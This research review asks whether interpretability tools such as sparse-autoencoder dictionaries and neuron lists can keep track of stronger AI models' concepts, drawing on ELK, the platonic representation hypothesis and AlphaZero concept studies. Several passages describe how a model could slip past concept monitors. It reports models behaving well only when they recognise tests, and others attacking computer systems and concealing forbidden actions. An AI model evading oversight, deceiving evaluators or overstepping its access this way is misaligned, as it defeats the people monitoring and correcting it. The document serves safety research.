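Some researchers think using dictionaries was a mistake. A model has a fixed number of neurons, so a list of neurons is complete from the start, and every researcher gets the same list. Researchers gave up on such lists because so many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. Cammarata, who worked with Olah on early studies of neurons and is now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they misread the evidence. Cammarata examined neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron twice, once for when it is strongly positive and once for when it is strongly negative. By a preliminary estimate, about 90 percent of these cases have one main function, another 7 percent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained.

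In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations each time the model ran raised its loss by only 2.9 percent. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of individual neurons. Using a description, another model could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. The researchers also removed neurons and substituted activations simulated from the descriptions, which repaired 73 percent of the damage that such a substitution could repair.

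If these results hold up, they solve the problem of differing runs and weaken the case that a dictionary is needed at all. They help less with rare concepts. Cammarata reports that in smaller image models one neuron covers many kinds of car, while larger models have separate neurons for specific cars. A list can therefore include every neuron and still group many concepts under one entry. Tigges and colleagues also found a neuron that responds mainly to Colorado but occasionally to tornadoes. A dangerous concept could likewise be a neuron's rare second use, missing from a label that describes only the main one. Descriptions are also least reliable when a neuron responds weakly.

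### Finding unknown concepts and detecting known ones

Smith's team at Google DeepMind reports that probes built from a few readable SAE entries mostly failed to beat ordinary probes on unfamiliar kinds of text. The team had expected them to be more robust, because an ordinary probe can use every number in an activation and so can pick up accidental patterns in its training examples. Part of the reason may be that the dictionary is incomplete, so the rebuilt activation lacks information that an ordinary probe can use. SAEs also did poorly at unlearning, which means making a model lose some chosen knowledge.

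The team gives another example from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to zero, because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. Anthropic's researchers found a direction that represented this recognition by comparing the activations for a single pair of prompts. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 percent. SAEs did no better than this direction, although researchers had worked on them for years, partly in the hope of finding cleaner directions.

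Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, accept such results but argue that they all come from tasks where people already know the concept and can collect examples of it. They argue that SAEs should be more useful for finding unknown concepts. An auditor might look for ones that bias a model's decisions, and a medical researcher for ones that predict patients' health. DeepMind's team largely agrees, and lists several discoveries that researchers made with SAEs, including a hidden goal in one model and evidence that models represent whether they know facts about a given person or thing.

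This division of labour suits the problem of new concepts better than the poor results on probes might suggest. Researchers could use an SAE to find a concept that nobody had thought of, then collect examples and train a probe to detect it. This can work with an incomplete dictionary, as long as it has an entry for that concept. Researchers may never find the concept if it is rare in the SAE's training text, or if the SAE happens to start from a random seed that doesn't produce an entry for it.

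### What DeepMind and Anthropic concluded

DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, hoping to get a readable version of any activation. In December 2025 they wrote that they had measured their progress badly. They had tried to rebuild activations more accurately with the same number of active entries, but nobody could say what a smaller error would let them do unless it reached zero. They learned more from concrete tasks, such as getting a model to reveal a goal that other researchers had trained into it. The team has reduced its work on SAEs and now recommends trying the simplest methods first. They don't rule out a nearly complete account of a model, but say it still feels far out of reach.

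Nanda, who leads the team, had already lowered the target. A summary of his July 2025 interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin suggests that catching 90 percent of a model's concepts 90 percent of the time should help if developers combine it with other safeguards. A monitor that good would catch a randomly chosen concept 81 percent of the time. But the concepts that SAEs miss are mostly rare, so the chance of catching a rare and dangerous concept could be much lower.

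Anthropic's team changed course later, more because of the models than because of SAEs. One reason was the concern that written reasoning will reveal less as models improve, for which Lindsey cites Claude Mythos 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Another was that Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" at the time. They can't wait for a full account of its mechanisms, which the team says has proved difficult to produce. The team has had more success with tools that translate activations into text. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

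## Why might a stronger model use concepts that the list lacks?

A stronger model can predict or plan in situations where a weaker one fails, perhaps because it represents things that the weaker model does not. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes an imaginary AI that protects a diamond by operating the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and motors. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes in a camera's current view and a possible series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. The AI considers many series of actions and carries out one whose predicted video people like.

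Some of these actions are too complicated for people to follow, and one series might let a thief take the diamond while the camera shows a picture of it. The predicted video would look fine, but the predictor probably couldn't have predicted that picture correctly without representing the trick somewhere. The information people need is therefore inside the model, but they need some idea of what to look for in order to find it.

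### Missing entries, unwatched entries and missing words

Suppose researchers made a dictionary of concepts from an early version of the vault's AI and chose some of its entries to monitor. A stronger version could get past the monitoring in three ways, and each needs a different remedy.

The dictionary may lack an entry. For example, the new version might represent "the camera is showing a fake picture", which the old version never represented. People have words for this concept, so they would recognise it in a new dictionary. They could also stage examples of it and train a probe on them.

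The dictionary may also have an entry that nobody monitors because it seems harmless. Perhaps the old version represented when the guards change shifts. If the new version uses that information to time a theft, a better dictionary won't help. Somebody has to realise that the entry matters, as in Soares's story about the AI that scheduled its requests to avoid review.

A stronger model may also use a concept that people have no word for. Christiano and colleagues imagine an attack that corrupts a computer's memory by exploiting an effect in transistors that people don't know about. The attack works under conditions that look harmless. A dictionary might well contain an entry for the effect, but people who looked at the inputs that activate it would see unremarkable temperatures and voltages, and might label it "electrical readings". Until they learned the physics, they also couldn't collect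 examples for a probe, because they couldn't tell which cases involved the effect.

Each of these problems needs separate evidence. For example, the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet had no entry for some London boroughs, which shows that a dictionary can lack concepts that people have names for, but not that models use concepts that people have no name for.

### When does a new concept show up as an error?

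Researchers might hope to detect new concepts without knowing what they are, by checking how well the old dictionary rebuilds the new model's activations. This works in some cases. Take a dictionary with two entries in a space of three dimensions:

- repair work: d₁ = (1, 0, 0)
- low light: d₂ = (0, 1, 0)

The stronger model has a new feature, for some way of tampering with the camera, in the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8). Its squared length is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The dictionary's best approximation is 0.6 times "repair work", or (0.6, 0, 0). That leaves (0, 0, 0.8), with a squared length of 0.64, so 64 percent of the new feature is unexplained, and anyone who checks the error will notice.

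Suppose there are only two dimensions, with repair work at d₁ = (1, 0) and low light at d₂ = (0, 1), and the tampering feature points in the direction (0.6, 0.8). Adding 0.6 of "repair work" to 0.8 of "low light" rebuilds it with zero error, so a reviewer would conclude that somebody was doing repairs in low light.

In the second example, the entries can be combined to produce any direction between them, including the new feature's. Two entries can't reach all of a three-dimensional space, so some new features there will leave an error. In a space of m dimensions, m + 1 suitably placed entries are enough to rebuild every possible activation, even though the strengths in an SAE can't be negative. The three directions for French, contracts and golf were already enough for a plane, and could have rebuilt the poem perfectly with contracts and golf each at 2. The largest dictionary that Bricken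 and colleagues built had 131,072 entries for 512 dimensions, far more than the minimum of 513.

The limit on active entries gives some protection, because matching a new feature exactly might take hundreds of them. But a rough match takes fewer. If those 131,072 entries pointed in random directions, the closest one would account for only about 4 percent of the new feature's squared length, while by a rough estimate 50 well-chosen entries would account for more than 80 percent. An SAE trained on other activations would probably select a worse set, but a new concept is likely to be related to familiar ones, which makes it easier to rebuild.

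A large gap can also be hard to notice because an activation usually contains many features at once. If the tampering feature in the first example makes up a tenth of an activation's squared length, its unexplained part adds about 6 percentage points to the error. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet already left up to 35 percent of the variation unexplained. A low error on a new model is therefore weak evidence that the old list still covers its concepts.

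Training a new SAE on the stronger model could help even in the two-dimensional example, because the sparsity penalty would favour a separate entry for tampering. Representing tampering with that entry takes a total strength of 1, compared with 1.4 for the two old entries together.

### Olah's curve

None of this shows how often stronger models will have concepts that people lack. An early and influential guess came from Chris Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) describes a curve Olah drew of how easily people can understand models as they become more capable. The curve starts high, since anyone can read the few coefficients of a simple statistical model. It then falls because somewhat larger models lack the capacity to properly express the concepts they need, so they use confused ones instead.

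After that the curve rises again. Olah had found clearer concepts in better image classifiers, and found InceptionV1, for instance, easier to understand than the older AlexNet. Olah expected this to continue until models reached roughly human performance. Beyond that point, their concepts would still be crisp but "increasingly alien", and the curve would fall a second time.

An old list can fail whether stronger models' concepts are becoming easier or harder for people to understand. While concepts are becoming easier to understand, a stronger model may replace one confused concept with several clear ones, like the car neurons in larger image models. The old list would lack entries for these, but people would have words for most of them. Missing words become the main problem only once concepts become harder to understand.

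The second fall could be gradual. In the comments on Hubinger's post, Olah confirmed the summary and guessed that AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, must have abstractions that human players lack. He hoped that people could still understand such abstractions with effort, and expected later ones to take "more and more effort". Hubinger suggested that the fall might not happen if AI systems helped people interpret the models.

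The evidence for the curve was thin. Daniel Filan, who reviewed the post about a year later, objected that researchers didn't know how the image classifiers built their seemingly human concepts. A wide enough search for the image that most strongly activated a neuron could produce bizarre, unrecognizable pictures. Filan also pointed out that a concept can be easy to understand and still hard to find. People understand one another's concepts well, but neuroscientists struggle to identify those concepts from the brain's wiring. The evidence also came entirely from the rising part of the curve, and Olah's prediction of a later fall was a guess about models that didn't exist yet.

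### Why training might find concepts that people lack

ARC's report gives a more specific reason to expect missing concepts. People improve their concepts by doing science in a broad sense, which includes reading, arguing, running experiments and making changes they can follow. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains a neural network, makes whatever small changes to the weights improve the network's predictions, whether or not anyone can follow them. Christiano and colleagues see no reason to expect the two processes to produce the same knowledge for the same effort. They compare a future version of AlphaFold, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second might cost much more to train. If so, a company that wanted only good predictions would end up with a model containing knowledge that nobody could explain.

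People could try to adopt the model's concepts. The report considers searching for the change to people's picture of the world that would most improve their predictions. Even if this search worked, the best picture might no longer contain anything like "diamond" or "robber". People could then predict what the camera would show, but they wouldn't know how to use the new picture to answer the question they cared about, whether the diamond is still in the room.

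The report describes several ways a model's concepts could differ from people's. A model might work at a lower level than people do and represent what is at each point in space. Finding the diamond would then mean checking every point for diamond, which is laborious but simple. A model might instead work at a higher level and predict events from laws about how ideas spread through a society, without representing what any individual believes. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy mismatches, where the model's concepts are neither higher nor lower level than people's and might not even look like concepts to a person. They say that large language models contain some structures people can recognise and many that people can't.

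ARC's researchers don't claim that any of this is likely. They look for training methods that would work in every case they can construct, so an example has to be plausible but needn't be probable. In their report, they accept that language models may mostly use human concepts that researchers haven't located yet. They were unsure whether the mismatch between human and model concepts made up 50 percent or only 5 percent of the remaining problem. They also hoped that the right translation would be obvious once somebody found it, even if people would have taken far longer to discover the model's picture of the world by themselves.

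The report also shows how a list could pass every test and still be wrong. Suppose researchers train an addition to the vault's predictor, called a reporter, to answer questions about the diamond. They can supply correct answers only for situations they understand. A reporter that honestly translated the predictor's knowledge would get all of these right, but so would one that worked out what a person watching the video would believe. A probe has the same weakness. On clips that people can judge correctly, a direction for "the diamond is there" and a direction for "a viewer would think the diamond is there" would both score 100%. Their scores would differ only once a stronger model found a trick that fools the viewer.

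In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made the much bolder claim that an AI doesn't build its thoughts from the concepts people use. He wrote that even the contents of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, were very likely "incredibly alien". Yudkowsky thinks learning from human text does little to make a model think as people do, because words record only the surface of human thought.

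The essay asserts this claim more than it argues for it. Templeton and colleagues later found a great many dictionary entries for Claude 3 Sonnet that people could recognise, which counts against the strongest form of the claim. Their result can't show what was in the part of the activations that the dictionaries failed to explain, or which concepts later models would use.

*AGI Ruin* also argues that using a detector of bad thoughts in training selects partly for better thoughts and partly for bad ones that are harder to detect. This argument doesn't require the model to have an alien mind. Suppose developers penalise a model whenever its "deception" entry is active. Training could lower the penalty by making the model honest, or by moving the same content to a direction that the detector doesn't cover. In the second case, the developers' own training would have created a gap in the list,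 even though deception is a familiar human concept.

### Would the concepts really be so strange?

Paul Christiano, who had led the work on ARC's report, answered Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He thought it very unclear whether AI systems would be so alien, and called Yudkowsky's confidence unjustified. He suggested they might understand much the same things as people but slightly better, or understand less and make up for it with speed. Even if text is a shallow record of human thought, predicting it gives a model feedback on every word, and the model may learn much about how to think from that feedback. It may also gain most of its scientific knowledge by explicit reasoning and experiment, in a form human scientists could recognise.

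For a list of concepts, Christiano's most important point is that AI systems, being fast and cheap, could transform the world well before they needed to understand much that people don't. Researchers would then have powerful AI whose concepts they could mostly read, and could use it to prepare for later systems with less familiar concepts. Christiano originally added that AI would by then have made human work on alignment obsolete, but later retracted that claim.

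This is a disagreement about likelihood and timing. The same essay lists as a real difficulty that an AI might exploit facts so unfamiliar that people wouldn't recognise the trick however long they studied it. The reply also has little bearing on missing or unwatched entries, because an AI with only human concepts could still use an ordinary one that nobody had thought to monitor.

A more theoretical reply is the natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that many different minds learning about the same world arrive at largely the same concepts. Wentworth (2021) set it out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, and divided it into three claims:

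- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a short summary contains all the information that matters far away from the system.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
- Convergence: many different kinds of mind learn and use approximately the same summaries.

One of Wentworth's examples is a box of perfectly elastic balls that bounce off one another. A full description gives the position and velocity of every ball, but any uncertainty about where the balls started soon grows until nobody can say where any of them is. Only the number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box remain predictable. A person, an alien or a neural network trying to predict how the box affects its surroundings would have little use for anything else, so they should all end up with the same few concepts.

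If the hypothesis is true, a stronger model should have few concepts that people lack words for, and researchers could expect to recognise most of what they find in it. Wentworth presented it as an empirical claim and said in 2021 that nobody yet had the tools to test it. Researchers have since compared many models' concepts with one another and with people's.

Even if the hypothesis is true, the list might have gaps. Energy is a natural summary of the box, yet nobody had the modern concept of energy before the nineteenth century. A model that learned about systems people haven't studied could find equally natural summaries that are new to people. People should be able to learn such concepts, but an existing list wouldn't include them. A commenter on Wentworth's post raised a different doubt, that the world may allow many useful sets of concepts. The existence of competing scientific schools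 is some evidence for this. If so, a model's concepts could be sensible and still differ from people's.

### Why a sudden jump matters

Suppose a stronger model has 1,200 new concepts that bear on safety, and a team of researchers can identify and explain 150 a month. If the concepts appear evenly over a year, the team gets 100 a month and keeps up. If all 1,200 appear in one week, the same team needs eight months, and for most of that time people are either using a model they can't check or waiting to use it.

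Gradual change also lets researchers compare each version with one they already understand, and new entries are easier to spot when most of the list is familiar. They can use the last version they trust to help interpret the next. After a large jump, little of the old list may apply, and they would have no intermediate model to compare with.

In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), Soares illustrates how new concepts could appear suddenly by imagining scientists who scan the brains of mammals throughout evolution. They decode the visual cortex, and their methods keep working up to the early primates. Then one species invents language and abstract mathematics, and methods that can show what an animal sees are of little use for reading its thoughts about topology. Soares expects something similar of AI, and thinks its concepts might "rapidly get totally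 uninterpretable" to a system like ARC's reporter.

Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) calls the jump a "sharp left turn", in which an AI starts to work very well in domains far beyond its training but its alignment doesn't carry over. Soares adds that the new abilities might not come from gradient descent at all. People gained most of their modern abilities from culture and textbooks, while their genes hardly changed. If an AI likewise built up new concepts while working, developers might have no training step at which to stop and update their tools.

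Even a reporter that kept up wouldn't satisfy Soares. To understand a mind that people can't, it would have to be a powerful AI itself, and somebody would have to make sure it kept reporting honestly. The same problem applies to Hubinger's hope that AI assistants could prevent the second fall in Olah's curve. The problem is smaller if change is gradual, because an assistant only slightly weaker than the model under study might be both capable enough to help and familiar enough to trust.

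Yudkowsky expects a jump in capability, largely by analogy with human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever left more descendants, and human instincts served that end well enough for a long time. Then technology advanced very quickly by evolutionary standards, people invented contraception, and many of the connections between instinct and reproduction broke at about the same time. He thinks a rapid gain in capability could similarly cause many of the conditions that alignment depends on to fail at once. A working list of concepts is plausibly one of those conditions.

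Christiano considers this a weak analogy and animal breeding a better one, because developers can shape training deliberately, as breeders do and evolution does not. If careful breeders had selected people for friendliness throughout, he thinks people would quite likely be friendly across the whole present range of human behaviour, and the method would plausibly fail only far beyond it. No foreseeable way of building AI requires a model to go from low to high intelligence in one step, because developers can keep training it as it improves. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes traces part of the dispute to different assumptions about how far AI will act on its own and how closely people will supervise it.

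But gradual change can still be fast. Christiano expects little time between weak AI systems and very strong ones, and thinks AI could go from having a large impact to making the world unrecognisable within years or even months. In *IIIc. Superalignment*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner considers going from recognisably human-level systems to "much more alien, vastly superhuman" ones in less than a year. In the example above, if the 1,200 concepts appeared evenly over three months, the team would still be 750 concepts behind at the end.

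Mistakes can also build up over small steps if nobody checks the labels. If each new version of a model leaves 95 percent of the correct labels still correct, and researchers keep copying the labels forward, only about 60 percent are correct after ten versions (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), even though no single update would look like a break. Researchers can limit these errors by rechecking and correcting the list at each version.

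Hubinger, who now works at Anthropic, argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that judging models by their behaviour will become harder as they improve, but that there is no similar fundamental reason for inspecting their thinking to become harder. A more capable model can act more convincingly during a test, but it isn't clearly better at not thinking about the test while it does so. This is a good reason to expect some sign of deception to remain in the activations. Researchers would still have to recognise that sign, and they could miss it if the model used a concept they had no word for, even if the model wasn't hiding anything.

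## Do stronger models' concepts resemble those of weaker models and people?

If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, capable models should have much the same concepts as one another and as people. Researchers can test part of this by comparing how existing models represent the same pictures and texts.

They can't compare activations number by number, because the 500th number in one model has nothing to do with the 500th in another. Instead they check whether two models treat the same items as similar. They give both models n items and find, for each item, the k others whose activations lie nearest to it in each model. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average share of neighbours that the two models have in common:

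mKNN(X, Y) = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_k^X(i) ∩ N_k^Y(i)| / k

Here X and Y are the two models' activations, N_k^X(i) is the set of item i's k nearest neighbours in the first model, and ∩ gives the neighbours in both models' sets. For example, with k = 3, if the nearest neighbours of a text about wolves are texts about dogs, foxes and sheep in one model and texts about dogs, foxes and forests in the other, the wolf text scores 2/3. With 1,024 items and 10 neighbours, two unrelated models would score about 0.01 (10/1,023) by chance.

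### The platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) applied this measure to 78 vision models with different designs, training tasks and data. Models that did well on a broad set of visual tasks resembled one another more than weak models did. The paper then compared vision models with language models by giving the vision models pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those in the vision models, even though it had learned only from text.

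Huh and his co-authors proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They expected this because a model that has to do many tasks has fewer workable ways to represent the world, a larger model is more likely to find the best of them, and training favours simple solutions. They also cited evidence that models' representations resemble people's. For example, the distances between language models' representations of colours roughly match how different the colours look to people.

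The similarity between vision and language models reached only 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of 10. That is well above chance, but Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference. Some of the gap probably comes from captions that leave out most of what is in a picture, since more detailed captions raised the score. The researchers also expected exceptions, since a system built for a single job, such as predicting protein shapes, might do better with shortcuts that no other system shares. Because developers often try to imitate human reasoning, models might become human-like even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

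The hypothesis offers less support for reusing an old list of concepts on a stronger model than it seems to. Huh and his co-authors summed up their results on vision models as "all strong models are alike, each weak model is weak in its own way". This predicts that strong models will resemble each other, not that they will resemble the weaker model the list came from. Strong models would also still score as similar to one another if they all had a useful concept that people lacked.

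### Which similarities survive a stricter test

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger models can look more alike by chance. Several common measures of similarity give higher scores when activations contain more numbers, even if the data are random and unrelated. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Increasing the number of layers in each model from 12 to 48 raises the number of pairs from 144 to 2,304, which makes a high score by chance more likely.

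Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the data so that pictures no longer went with their own captions, recalculating the best match, and repeating this many times. They counted only the part of a real score that was higher than about 95 percent of the shuffled scores. They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. One common measure, CKA, compares the whole pattern of similarities among the items. The correlation between CKA scores and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models become alike in which items are neighbours, but not in the distances between items or in the overall arrangement.

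*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison mixes two questions, because the nearest-neighbour score depends only on which items are related, whereas CKA also depends on how strongly they are related. The paper introduces a large-scale measure that does not compare distances. For each model, it joins all n items into one network, using the n − 1 links with the smallest total length, and then counts the links that two models' networks share. More capable models were generally more alike by this measure too, even after the shuffling correction, so the agreement extends beyond small neighbourhoods.

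It weakened when You and colleagues also required the distances to match. They gave each shared link a weight of

w = exp(−|log d₁ − log d₂| / τ)

where d₁ and d₂ are its lengths in the two models, after rescaling, and a smaller τ makes the test stricter. If the lengths differ by 10 percent, the weight is 0.91 at τ = 1 but less than 0.0001 at τ = 0.01, which was only their middle setting. Two models could therefore agree roughly about distances and still do badly on this test.

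Other recent work is also mixed. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports evidence that models trained to predict the same environment converge, within limits set by their architecture. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical critique, warns that some of the apparent agreement may come from spurious correlations, and suggests studying how models use their representations in tasks. Shuffling removes agreement due to chance, but it would not remove an accidental pattern that two models both learned from overlapping training data.

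All this evidence also comes from models that are weak by current standards. The language models in the 204 pairs belonged to the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families, which date from 2022 and 2023. The evidence therefore can't show whether Olah was right that concepts become alien again once models pass human ability.

### From similar neighbours to matching concepts

Two models can group texts the same way without having the same features, so joining parts of different networks is a more demanding test. Huh and colleagues review several experiments in which researchers connected the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a simple conversion, and the combined network still worked. In one experiment, a part trained on English worked with a part trained on another language, such as French, without any learned conversion. Another team found individual neurons that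 responded to the same patterns across a range of vision models.

But being able to convert one model's activations into another's doesn't mean that their concepts match. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues, 2026) separates the two properties. In the earlier example of blue and red squares and circles, one model's dictionary might list colours and shapes, while another's lists the four kinds of object. A rule could correctly convert the activation for every object even though no entry in the first dictionary had a counterpart in the second. In the paper's experiments, SAEs trained to have one of these properties did not reliably acquire the other.

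They also found that methods failed to match real activations item by item when they had no paired examples, in which the same item is represented in both systems. Pairing as little as 1 percent of the data was enough when combined with their other training goals. To check that the matches made sense to people, they showed participants the images that most strongly activated one entry and asked which of two other sets belonged to its counterpart. The odds of a correct choice were 2.75 times as high for well-matched dictionaries as for dictionaries trained without any matching. If participants had only been guessing with the unmatched dictionaries, they would have been right about 73 percent of the time with the well-matched ones, which still leaves many errors. This test used images, and entries for something abstract, such as a motive, may be harder to match.

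A low match rate between a weak and a strong model would be hard to interpret. Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs trained on the same model, with only the seed changed, shared 42 percent of their entries. So if the dictionaries of two different models shared 40 percent, the stronger model might still have no new concepts. Even with a 95 percent match rate, the unmatched 5 percent could include a dangerous new concept.

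### Chess concepts that people lacked

More direct evidence of new concepts comes from AlphaZero, a chess program trained only on games against itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in the program that were absent from human play, then tried to teach them to grandmasters.

They first checked whether AlphaZero was likely to have concepts that human players lack. They ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network and counted the independent directions covered by each set of activations. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions and the human games covered 7,857, about 5 percent fewer.

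To find individual concepts, the researchers used positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. For each position, the program's search through possible continuations supplied a preferred line of play and some worse ones. The researchers then looked for a direction v that satisfied

v · z_t⁺ ≥ v · z_t⁻

at every step t, where z_t⁺ is the activation along the preferred line and z_t⁻ the activation along a worse one. Such a direction might represent something that the preferred plan increases, such as the activity of the pieces. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality. Many directions can meet these conditions, so they chose the one whose numbers had the smallest total size, which tends to leave most of them at zero.

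This produced many candidates, some of them familiar ideas or patterns that applied to only one position. The researchers first kept only those that another AI could learn. To test this, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20 percent of the positions illustrating a concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on the rest. This removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. They then tried to rebuild each remaining direction, once from the main directions in AlphaZero's games and once from those in human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better match, which removed 27.1 percent of the remaining candidates. At these rates, about 17 of 1,000 candidates would pass both tests.

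Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, each attempted puzzles illustrating three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
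| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. Each stage had about four puzzles per concept, so one lucky answer could change the result for a concept. The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied other AlphaZero games. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may partly have learned to look for counterintuitive moves in general, though they think such experienced players are less prone to this. They did include a comparison for the AI students, which learned much more from examples of a concept than from random positions.

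In one puzzle, the novelty was an unfamiliar combination of two ideas players already knew: provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens. The grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to that square. The pawn's advance weakened the black king's defences, so White could later give up the queen for two lesser pieces and come out ahead. Without that advance, the sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster had solved none of the first four puzzles, but solved two of four new ones after studying the concept behind this puzzle.

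People can therefore learn to use a machine's concept from examples, before they have a word for it. But the first filter selected concepts for being teachable, so 8 in 13 is not an estimate of the share of all new concepts that experts could learn. The 97.6 percent that failed is not the share they couldn't learn either, since many of those concepts were probably familiar or too narrow to matter. The study doesn't show how many useful but hard-to-teach concepts an AI might have.

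Safety researchers would also need to understand a concept, beyond using it correctly. The study described the concepts it found but warned that the descriptions might not capture their full depth. Incomplete descriptions matter little in chess, because players can follow a plan to the end and see who wins. An auditor could learn to recognise an unfamiliar concept in a language model and might still not know what harm it could do.

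### How much does chess say about language models?

AlphaZero had no human games to copy, so any concepts it shares with people must have come from the game itself. The 2022 study *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that researchers could accurately predict many human chess concepts from its activations. This is better evidence for natural abstractions than finding human concepts in a language model, which could have learned them from human writing. It is also compatible with the later study, because a program can have most human concepts and some others.

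In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different chess program, a network with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level and has the same basic architecture as a language model. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 percent accuracy in early layers, but only 50 to 65 percent in deeper ones. They concluded that the deeper layers "drift toward alien representations". However, the network may be choosing a move by then and no longer need a separate record of who controls the centre, or it may store that record in a form that the researchers' methods miss. The drop in accuracy therefore isn't evidence that new concepts have replaced the human ones.

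Language models might have fewer unfamiliar concepts than AlphaZero because they learn so much from human text. But developers also train them by trial and error on tasks such as programming and mathematics, which is closer to self-play. The AlphaZero method also relied on the program's search to show which plan was better, and on a large record of expert games to measure novelty against. Both are unusually easy to get in chess. There is no similar record of everything people know about persuasion, for example.

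Even if mathematicians can follow a proof that a language model found, they may not share the model's concepts. A proof is written for readers in the shared language of mathematics, so it gives little evidence of the concepts the model used internally to find it.

### New words for machine concepts

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) recommends coining a word for any concept that a model has and people lack, because existing words can be misleading even when they seem to fit. Researchers who label a direction "honesty", for example, may have found "a machine concept that has some overlap with human concepts". People could use the new word to refer to the concept briefly and combine it with ordinary language, as they do with "doomscroll". The paper also holds that a language model has an infinite number of concepts to understand, not a finite set of features. If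 so, no list could be complete, and the strict form of enumerative safety would be impossible.

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested a way to teach a model new words for concepts. They added a made-up word to the model's vocabulary and collected examples of text that showed the intended concept. They then trained only the new word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word when it enters the model. They could use the new words in instructions to control flattery, wrong answers, text length and some more complex concepts.

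Hewitt and colleagues then asked the model what the new words meant. It described a word trained on incorrect answers as "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". To check a description, they put it in the prompt in place of the new word and measured whether the model's output changed in the intended way.

This test shows whether a description works on the model, not whether it informs a person. An incorrect answer can be complete and coherent, so someone who read only the description above would misunderstand the concept. The team also found what they call machine-only synonyms, words that people see as unrelated but that affect the model similarly. A description made of such words could pass the test without helping an auditor understand the concept.

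The experiments mostly started from concepts people already had, such as flattery, because a person had to supply the examples. For an unknown concept, the examples would have to come from the model, perhaps from the texts that most activate an unlabelled SAE entry. People could then use the new word in questions to the model while working out what it meant.

### Averages can hide a rare concept

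Two models can have a high average similarity and still differ in a dangerous way. If they agree on all the neighbours of 1,023 texts and on none of the neighbours of one other text, their nearest-neighbour score is about 0.999, even if that one text is the only one about tampering with a camera. A sample may also miss a rare concept entirely, since a concept that appears in one text in a million has only about a 0.1 percent chance of appearing in a random sample of 1,024.

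Researchers could compare the models on texts chosen to cover deception, sabotage and safety tests. This would show whether a stronger model represents familiar dangers in much the same way as its predecessor, which would be useful to know before relying on an old probe. It wouldn't reveal a concept that nobody could write a test item for. The AlphaZero study suggests starting from cases where a stronger and a weaker version choose differently, then looking for what differs inside them. Language models have no equivalent of AlphaZero's search to rank the alternatives, so researchers would need another way to tell which choice was better.

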